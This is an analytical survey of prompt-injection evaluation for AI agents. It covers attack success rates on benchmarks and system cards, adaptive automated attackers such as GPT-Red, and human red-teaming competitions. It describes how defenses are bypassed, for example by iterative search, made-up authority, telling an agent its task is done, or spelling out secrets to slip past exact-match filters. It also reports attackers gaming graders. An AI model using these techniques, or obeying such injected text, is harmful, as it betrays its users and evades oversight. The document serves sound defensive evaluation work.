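An overall ASR that gives each pair the same weight counts the office suite more than twice as heavily as Slack because the developers wrote more tasks for it. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack pairs, which alone add about 15 percentage points to the overall rate. Debenedetti's team suggests that Slack is so vulnerable because attackers control much of the text its tools return. For a company whose agent mainly reads chat messages, the 92% is more relevant than the average.

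The 629 pairs also provide less information than 629 unrelated tests would. They reuse 27 attack goals, and a model that refuses to send money to a stranger during one user task will probably refuse during most others too. A margin of error that treats the pairs as independent is therefore too narrow.

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much of the decision the user leaves to outside text. Some requests specify everything, such as changing the user's address to one given in the request. Others name the action but leave the details to a file, such as paying a bill. A third kind leaves the action open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defense, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases of the third kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two. A benchmark with more open-ended requests would have produced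 a higher attack success rate for the same model and attack.

The success rate also depends on how the attack is worded. Debenedetti and colleagues moved the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4o between about 23% and 48% by changing only a couple of words. They also tried four fixed attacks on each task and kept the most effective, which raised the rate by roughly another 10%.

AutoDojo, the adaptive benchmark that Ma and colleagues built on AgentDojo, scores attacks in nearly the opposite way. A single injected text must work across all the user tasks that would lead an agent to the same hotel review or email, because a real attacker often doesn't know what the user will ask for. This requirement is realistic for a public web page, but it probably underestimates an attacker who knows the victim and can write a text for one expected request.

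### One attempt or many

A success rate per attempt and a success rate per scenario can differ enormously, and converting one into the other requires knowing how vulnerability is spread over the scenarios. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds in scenario *i*. Then

per-attempt rate = average of *pᵢ*

per-scenario rate after *k* independent attempts = 1 − average of (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*

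If every scenario has the same probability *p*, the second expression becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises quickly toward 1 as *k* grows. For a given per-attempt average, this equal spread produces the highest per-scenario rate. If a few scenarios account for most of the successes, further successes mostly come from scenarios that the attacker has already broken.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, come from a test that the security company Gray Swan built from strong attacks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The table compares these figures with two simple statistical models. One assumes that every case has the same risk per attempt. The other assumes that 63% of cases have a 7.5% risk per attempt and that the rest are immune.

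| Attempts | Reported | Same risk in every case | 63% vulnerable, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The equal-risk model's estimate is a little too high at ten attempts and badly wrong at a hundred. The two-group model fits all three figures well, although it is surely too simple, and a smoother spread of risks could fit as well. Either way, the vulnerability must be concentrated in some of the cases.

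The other 37% may not be immune. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding would still fail a hundred times in a row about 90% of the time. An attacker who can send thousands of emails might therefore succeed in some of these cases too.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published results from a test of Claude Code, its programming agent, and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Willison reports that Anthropic had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test the versions available on July 17. The test had 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, which Trajectory Labs kept from Anthropic so that the company couldn't tune its models to them. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, where an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's permission.

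If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For *n* = 720, the bound is about 0.4%.

But the testers used only 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. If an attack that fails once in a scenario always fails there, the other nine runs add no information, so the sample has only 72 independent results and the bound rises to about 4%. This bound holds however strongly the ten runs are correlated, as long as the scenarios are independent.

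The truth may lie between the two. Statisticians use a correlation ρ to measure how alike the runs within a scenario are, from 0 for no more alike than runs from different scenarios to 1 for identical. With ten runs per scenario, 720 attempts contain about as much information as

720 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. A ρ of 0.5 would leave about 131 independent attempts and a bound of about 2.3%. A test with no successes can't reveal ρ, because every run had the same outcome.

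The two-group model for Opus 4.5 implies a ρ of only about 0.03, which would put the bound near 0.5%. The right ρ here is probably higher, because repeating the same attack should give more uniform results than trying new ones. The tested model's settings also matter. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, so repeating a run would add almost no information.

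Both bounds also assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) says that in late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported success rates of roughly 60 to 80% against auto mode on a small sample. Heaton argues that the zero was probably an honest result for a narrower question than most people would assume, and this seems right. Trajectory Labs measured how often 72 chosen scenarios led to a successful attack, and Rehberger's attack was not one of them.

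Rehberger's percentage is uncertain because the sample is small. It measures how reliably one attack works, not how often users of Claude Code will encounter such an attack. Estimating that would require data on what attackers actually do, which neither test included.

### Figures from system cards

In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat highlighted the card's sharpest contrast, between a restricted coding environment and an agent that operates a graphical interface. Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding result from the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* compares several models on a general prompt injection test by Gray Swan.

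| Model | Setting and safeguards | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
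| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, auto mode on | 129 scenarios | 0% |

For Opus 4.6, the setting made far more difference than the safeguards. The model resisted every attack in the coding environment, but with a graphical interface, attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases even with safeguards on. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly misjudge how the model behaves on a desktop. As with Opus 4.5, the successful attacks in the graphical setting were concentrated in certain cases. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success in every case, 200 attempts would break practically all of them, but in more than a fifth of the cases every attempt failed.

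The 0.41% for Fable 5 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If it is a share of scenarios, 200 attempts at each scenario broke 0.41% of them. If it is a share of attempts, there were 0.82 successes per scenario on average, which could be spread over as many as 82% of the scenarios or confined to fewer than 1%.

The drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test looks like real progress, but the ranking of the three best models is less certain. If the test had 1,000 independent cases per model, chance alone could easily produce the gap of 0.8 percentage points between Opus 5 and Fable 5. These rates also may not be directly comparable with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts, since Gray Swan may have used different attacks.

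Opus 5's 0% attack success rate in the browser applies only with auto mode turned on. If the 129 scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 2.3%, but only for scenarios like those in the test.

Anthropic keeps replacing the models that these figures describe. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production, so the results describe the model better than the product. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so resistance to injections and refusal to help malicious users don't necessarily improve together.

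Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* followed on November 9, 2026. The rates for Fable 5 may not apply to Fable 5.2, because further training can change how a model treats outside text even when the defenses around it stay the same.

### Low scores without a robust defense

A fixed attack may fail for reasons that have little to do with the defense. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. Any defense they added to this model would have seemed almost perfect. The attack has been public since 2024, so newer models may have learned to resist this particular attack.

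Haiku may also be fairly robust in general. With DRIFT in place, AutoDojo's attacks raised the ASR on Haiku from 0.3% to 1.5%, which is still low. In either case, the low ASR is mostly due to the model, and a reader can see this only if the paper also gives the undefended rate.

A benchmark's mix of tasks can also make a defense look better. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter that has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text. The filter lowered the ASR to 7.5%, largely because many of the user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker usually wants to send or change something. In 17% of the pairs of user task and attack, the tools needed for the user's task would also have been enough for the attack. The filter would do worse on a benchmark with more such pairs.

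A defense can also lower the ASR by stopping the agent from working. In Ma's tests, the detectors PIGuard and Protect AI removed so much harmless text that they cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

The fourth possibility is that the defense has learned to recognize well-known attacks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. PIArena is a platform for combining different attacks, defenses and datasets. The main experiment used 13 datasets of tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents, mostly without tools. The injected text was meant to make a small Qwen model insert a phishing link, promote a product, falsely deny the user access or fake a system failure.

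The team compared two fixed attacks. One combines several well-known tricks for getting a model to follow an injected instruction, and the other just states the instruction. Without a defense, the tricks raised the average ASR from 56% to 72%. Against five of the eight defenses, however, the plain instruction worked better. DataSentinel, for instance, let through 26% of the plain injections but only 12% of those with tricks. These defenses seem to react partly to the tricks, so a benchmark that uses only well-known attacks makes them look stronger than they are.

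Geng and colleagues also used an attack that rewrites the injected text in response to the defense. Against PISanitizer, a filter that Geng had helped to develop, the ASR was 4% with the well-known tricks, 11% with the plain instruction and 86% with the rewritten text. Only Attention Tracker kept the ASR for rewritten text near zero, at 1%, but it reduced the average utility score from 0.74 to 0.15 when there was no attack.

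Defenses that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another. The next table gives the ASR for four of these defenses against fixed attacks. The first two benchmarks contain simple text tasks and the other three involve agents.

| Defense | Open-Prompt-Injection | SEP | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% |
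| DataSentinel | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

DataSentinel stopped every attack in Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark built by several of DataSentinel's developers, but almost none in AgentDyn. PISanitizer did well on every benchmark except WASP, which uses web pages, where it made no real difference. Geng's team used different models for different benchmarks, so the models may explain part of the variation. Even so, a developer could make almost any of these defenses look good by choosing which benchmark to report.

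PIArena uses a language model to decide whether each attack succeeded, a weakness that AgentDojo was designed to avoid. The PIArena team checked 100 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with 98. The model also reported successful attacks in about 1% of cases where there was no attack, because some of the ordinary tasks resembled the injected ones. A difference of one or two percentage points on PIArena is therefore very weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

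Some of the highest recent figures for commercial models also come from PIArena. On one question-answering dataset, the plain injected instruction succeeded in 70% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5, 83% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are far higher than the near-zero results in recent system cards, but they measure something different. The attacks tried to change what the model wrote, for example by adding an advertisement, rather than to make an agent send money or delete files. PIArena's basic setup also joins the user's request and the untrusted document into one string, so training a model to distrust tool results may help little.

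## Automated attackers that adapt to the defense

In a typical adaptive test, a program generates injections, runs them against the defended system, scores the results and bases its next attempts on the most promising injections. It continues until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two senses in which papers use the word "adaptive". A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defense works, while an "iterative-adaptive" attacker revises its attacks after seeing what the target does with them. AutoDojo's attacker is only iterative-adaptive, and the attacker Narisetty and colleagues used against Progent was only defense-adaptive. A strong test needs an attacker with both qualities and a budget large enough for its revisions to improve the attacks.

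### Learning from failed attempts

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They built 21 scenarios in which a model performs a task, such as reviewing a paper or scoring a vendor, while an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models five times per scenario, for 945 contests in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept a memory of all of them, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

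In the first round, the attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15, they had succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and the rates were still rising. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gave a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, which implies about 13 more successes in total.

An attacker will usually do better with 15 attempts than with one even if it learns nothing, so a control experiment on three of the scenarios is more informative than the gap between the first round and the last. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with 15 attempts but no memory won none. The gap may be smaller on other tasks, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development to let attacks succeed over several rounds. The defenders also had no tools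 and only produced text.

Memory helps the defender too. In another control, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender forgot earlier rounds and in 17 of 54 when it remembered them. Many real agents lack this memory, since an assistant may handle each incoming email in a new session.

A real attacker may have to avoid many visible failures, but can often practice elsewhere. Jain and colleagues recorded successful sequences of inputs and replayed them unchanged. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against a different one. Practice is therefore most useful to an attacker who knows which model the victim uses and can rent access to it.

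### How the twelve-defense study worked

Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques: three that change the prompt, three that train the model, four detectors and two that depend on a secret. Because they didn't choose at random, the twelve failures don't show what share of all published defenses would fail. They left out CaMeL and similar systems, which fix a plan before the agent reads outside text. In most of the selected scenarios an injection could not change that plan, so the attack was certain to fail. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such systems on tasks where the plan does depend on outside data.

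Apart from a competition for human attackers, they used three families of attack:

- **Gradient search** requires white-box access. The team considers it unreliable for text and used it on only one defense, which targets jailbreaks.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks and rewards it according to how the defended system responds. The attacker used the probabilities that the target assigned to particular outputs, and it received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.
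- **Evolutionary search** has one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another rates how close each came to success. It used the target's visible behavior and, against detectors, their verdicts and confidence scores.

For the search attack, the team selected 80 pairs of user task and injection from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and office environments. They left out the banking environment because they thought it was less realistic for today's agents. The attacker could query the system up to 800 times per pair. The next table gives the results without any added defense, although Meta-SecAlign is itself trained to resist injections.

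| Model | AgentDojo's standard attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

In the last row, the standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so a developer who tested with that attack alone would have found nothing to fix. With any of seven defenses added, the standard attack still succeeded in 0% of cases, while the search attack succeeded in 47% to 81%. Some of the defenses may have helped a little, but with 80 cases, a difference of less than about ten percentage points could easily be chance.

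In successful searches, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. These medians understate the work needed against the more resistant systems because they exclude failed searches. Most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several independent searches per case would also have broken GPT-5 Mini much more often, but they did not test this.

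They warn readers not to compare the headline rates across defenses, because the tests differed. For example, an attack on StruQ succeeded if the output contained a set phrase, while an attack on the AgentDojo defenses had to cause a harmful action. The AgentDojo results are closer to a fair comparison because they mostly share the same cases. But a defense that lowers the attack success rate can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. PIGuard reduced the search attack's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

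### Similar results from other teams

Six months before the twelve-defense study, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight defenses for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50% against each. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, describe those attacks as white-box. The results are therefore weaker evidence about commercial models whose weights are secret, but the attacks are a fair test for open models.

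*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) used black-box attacks to test seven defenses on two small open models. All seven defenses also appear in the twelve-defense study. The paper compared the attacker's best result from a set of fixed attacks with the best from six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against this group.

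Part of that rise may come from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. The fixed attacks would presumably also have succeeded more often on those 40. The direction of the result agrees with the other studies, but the size of the gap is unreliable.

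### The filter that never leaked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) found a defense that held completely. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an attacker try to extract them through ordinary conversation. Both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The researchers tested nine configurations: an undefended chatbot, six single defenses, all six combined, and the combination without its output filter. That filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt.

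After 25 rounds of ten attempts each, none of the single defenses had leaked everything, and several had leaked only small parts of the instructions. In longer campaigns, all the single defenses except the output filter eventually leaked nearly everything. Screening the user's messages failed in round 39, while security rules placed at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277. The attacker usually spent many rounds getting almost nothing and then extracted the secrets in a single step, so a short test could easily have ended just before the defense failed.

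The filter had no recorded leaks, alone or combined with the other defenses. The paper reports this result for 15,000 attacks over six runs, but six runs of the stated length would total 30,000.

The attacker's goal in this test was narrow. The chatbot had no tools and read no outside documents, and the filter had a list of the exact strings it had to protect. An email assistant has no such list for most of what it might do wrong, since a payment to a thief needn't contain any forbidden text.

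The zero also depends heavily on how leaks were scored. Both the filter and the scorer checked for exact matches, so a secret the model had encoded or spelled out letter by letter would have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding a check for reworded leaks.

The full combination without the filter did better than the paper's summary suggests. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.10 out of 1. Leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30, so the scorer detected no secrets, only the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. Six of the seven researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's products. The paper's advice to enforce limits in ordinary code is sound, but systems such as CaMeL and FIDES provide better evidence for it.

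### When the grader is wrong

An adaptive attacker optimizes for whatever the grader rewards, so it can exploit the grader's mistakes. In the twelve-defense study, the reinforcement-learning attacker got a high score against StruQ by repeating the target phrase many times. Language models tend to continue a repeated phrase, so the score was weak evidence about the defense. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. They also warn that a language model used as a grader can be fooled in much the same way as the model under test.

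Small error rates matter more in a long search than in a fixed benchmark. Suppose a grader wrongly reports success in 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent. In a benchmark with one attempt per case, this adds at most one percentage point to the attack success rate. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and stops at the first reported success, the chance of at least one false success is

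1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Programs that inspect the outcome make mistakes too. AgentDojo's checks failed on some entries in the human competition, and judges had to settle appeals. Jain and colleagues note that their checks could miss a secret that the model revealed in the middle of a refusal, which would make a defense look too strong. The checks could also count it as a failure when the model approved code that it had first repaired, which would make a defense look too weak.

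### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model that it had trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training as self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve together:

1. The software picks a task, a defender and a place that an outsider could plausibly edit, such as an email or a web page.
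2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises.
3. It submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real outsider couldn't.
4. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
5. Training updates both models, so each faces a harder opponent next time.

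GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training took about as much computing power as the corresponding stage for the company's commercial models. Early experiments with a single defender often produced an attacker that used only a narrow range of strategies. Training against many defenders rewarded the attacker for finding each one's particular weaknesses.

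OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares its automated attacker with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and the humans did in 13%. Some of this advantage comes from practicing on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did much better once it could query the target, though not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

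GPT-Red also successfully attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, takes orders over Slack and sets prices. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to mark an expensive item down to 50 cents, had it order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order.

GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or span several turns of conversation. The software usually specifies where to put the attack, so GPT-Red's results are weak evidence of whether it could find a new way into a system. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, it was no faster than GPT-5.5 at the easy ones, but it kept making progress on harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled.

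OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. This figure is an average over attempts, so it shouldn't be compared with the earlier 84%, which is a share of scenarios. A low rate is also expected from a model trained against this attacker. None of the human attacks recorded in the competition worked on GPT-5.6, after a person corrected one grading error, but those attacks were not adapted to the new model. On kinds of tasks and strong attacks that OpenAI had held back from training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time, depending on the test. Grading noise accounts for some of the failures. A strong adaptive attacker that wasn't used in training would be a better test.

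### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Developers often collect successful attacks from an automated attacker and train their model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He et al., November 2026) tested whether a larger collection produces a stronger defense, using two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

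The team trained separate copies of the model on each collection, using two methods, and did the same with Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested every copy on 40 different tasks with three attacks absent from its training, two of which were adaptive. The table gives the number of tasks that the most successful attack broke.

| Model and training method | PISmith's larger set | RL-Hammer's smaller set |
|---|---|---|
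| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating good responses | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitating good responses | 8 | 6 |

The larger set gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups, but only the first difference is large, and with 40 tasks even that could be chance. On Llama the two sets were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. On Qwen the sizes did differ, but the larger set gave a weaker defense with one training method and a stronger one with the other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen model. The experiment gives reason to doubt that 2,850 extra attacks made the defense much better, but it doesn't establish that more attacks make a defense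 worse.

The likely explanation is that many of the attacks were the same one in different words. Rewarding an attacker only for success does not discourage it from repeating a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these target the wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

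To compare attacks by strategy rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies and scored how well these explained a separate group of attacks, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If an attacker keeps discovering new strategies, the score should rise as its collection of attacks grows. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE's own attacker, which earns extra reward for a successful attack that the known strategies don't explain, reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. Language models produced the descriptions and the scores, so the exact values depend on how those models described and scored the attacks.

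Damianakis and Psounis cite an automated attacker called ASPIRE, which its developers ran in two modes. When it focused on refining attacks that already worked, it succeeded in 45.5% of cases and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 40.0% and 81 when it focused on trying new ones. Someone comparing only attack success rates would therefore choose the mode that found far fewer vulnerabilities.

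A fix can work against some attacks and not others. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 contests to none in two scenarios where attackers made up an authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in a scenario about protecting a password.

Damianakis and Psounis express the problem for testing as an inequality. Let *C* be the set of all classes of attack, and let *R_c* be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best attack of class *c*. A test that tries only some of the classes, *S*, can overestimate the system's resistance to its most dangerous class but never underestimate it:

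min over *S* of *R_c* ≥ min over *C* of *R_c*

In Google's testing of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model survived 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model survived in only 36%. A perfect search would not have done better under that restriction, so the general attacker must have underused a technique that worked.

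Damianakis and Psounis's system, AutoPI, tries to avoid such gaps by working through a published list of 132 variants of 34 techniques. On AgentDojo, with an open Qwen model as the target, it found successful attacks using more than 90% of the techniques. None of three rival attackers got above 65%. AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it writes its attacks from the same list that defines the techniques. They reduce this problem by labeling every attacker's successes from the text alone and by measuring diversity without the list as well. But any such list contains only the techniques its compilers knew about, so failing to find a new technique would not lower an attacker's coverage score.

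## Human red-teaming

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their automated search found. People might invent one, so several organizations have paid large groups to attack agents. The results take some care to interpret because participants differ enormously in skill and choose which targets to try and when to give up.

### The competition in the twelve-defense study

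Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. It covered five of the twelve defenses they studied: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, PromptGuard, the Protect AI Detector and MELON. For each defense, they picked one user task and one injection task from AgentDojo. Participants could attack six models on that pair of tasks (counting different reasoning settings separately), with and without the defense. They wrote the injected text, and the software inserted it into the benchmark and ran the agent. Each model appeared under a pseudonym, and the participants didn't know that some of the systems had defenses.

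A submission counted only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and finished the user's task. Its score was 5,000 minus its length in tokens. The shortest successful injection in each challenge earned $200, and the seven highest scorers shared another $14,600. In the main results, Nasr and colleagues dropped the requirement that the agent finish the user's task, to match their automated tests. By that count, people produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

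The team then compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a model. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

This comparison is between hundreds of people and a single run of a program. If each of 300 people had only a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would almost certainly succeed. The collective figure is the right one for a company whose agent anyone can attack, since one success is enough to do damage. It is much less informative about whether a person is a better attacker than a program.

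A comparison with individuals is fairer, but only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse. A lead of two scenarios by the best of three people could easily be luck. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, whereas the search had the same budget for each.

The 29 scenarios are the cases that the competition and the search had in common, not a random sample. They probably involve only a handful of different tasks, because the competition used one pair per defense. The paper doesn't list them, and its detailed results show a success rate of 0.0% for some systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON and GPT-5 with the Protect AI Detector. Those systems may not be among the 29, a few successes may have rounded down to zero, or some attacks may have counted only under the looser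 rule. The claim that people broke everything applies to the 29 scenarios, not to every system in the competition.

### Why some defended systems looked weaker

The share of submissions that worked was far below 100%, and often only a few percent. The next table shows each defense's range across the six models.

| Defense | Success rate without it | Success rate with it | Models on which the rate rose / fell |
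|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 1.9–11.1% | 0.0–2.4% | 1 / 5 |
| PromptGuard | 0.6–9.3% | 1.0–23.8% | 5 / 1 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 0.2–14.3% | 0.2–12.0% | 3 / 2 |
| Spotlighting | 0.2–28.8% | 0.4–43.7% | 4 / 2 |
| Protect AI Detector | 0.0–12.8% | 0.0–32.5% | 4 / 0 |

In 17 of the 30 comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, PromptGuard seemed to raise the success rate from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard only flags suspicious text, so it is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, different people attempted the defended and undefended versions, or participants refined an injection on one version and then reused it on the other. The prize for brevity may also have distorted the rates, because it gave anyone with a working injection a reason to keep submitting shorter ones, all of which counted toward the average.

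MELON's results are more encouraging, since the rate fell on five of the six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON therefore probably stops many attacks by people who don't know it is there. The search attack did better against MELON once it had a description of the defense, and human attackers presumably would have too. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers the details of every defense, though their own competition did not.

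### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition that Microsoft ran with a simulated email assistant. Participants emailed the assistant to try to make it send a message to a particular address. This contest did tell them how each defense worked in general, but not the exact system prompt or the name of the tool. They couldn't read the model's output, though the website showed them which steps of the attack had worked.

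The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 621 registered participants, who made 370,724 submissions. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) lists a $10,000 prize pool and bonus points for solving a level early or solving one that few others could. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past the defenses, and cause a tool call with the right contents. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded.

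Emails that evaded the detectors triggered the tool less often, in about 4% of cases compared with about 19% for emails the detectors caught. Wording innocuous enough to evade a detector also seems less effective at persuading the model.

The share of successful submissions depends heavily on how teams make their attempts. A team may fail hundreds of times on one level and then use its solution on several others. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report a team success rate, which is the share of teams attempting a level that eventually solved it. One level required teams to make GPT-4o mini extract a figure from another email. Of the teams that tried, 60% beat a text classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 32% beat a language model acting as a judge, and 17% beat all the defenses together. A large share of determined teams can therefore beat a defense that stops more than 99% of submissions.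 The team rate also depends on which teams attempt each level, and the harder levels may have attracted the stronger teams.

Teams that beat the text classifier made 89 submissions on average before their first success, and those that beat the judge made 506. The counts varied very widely between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded.

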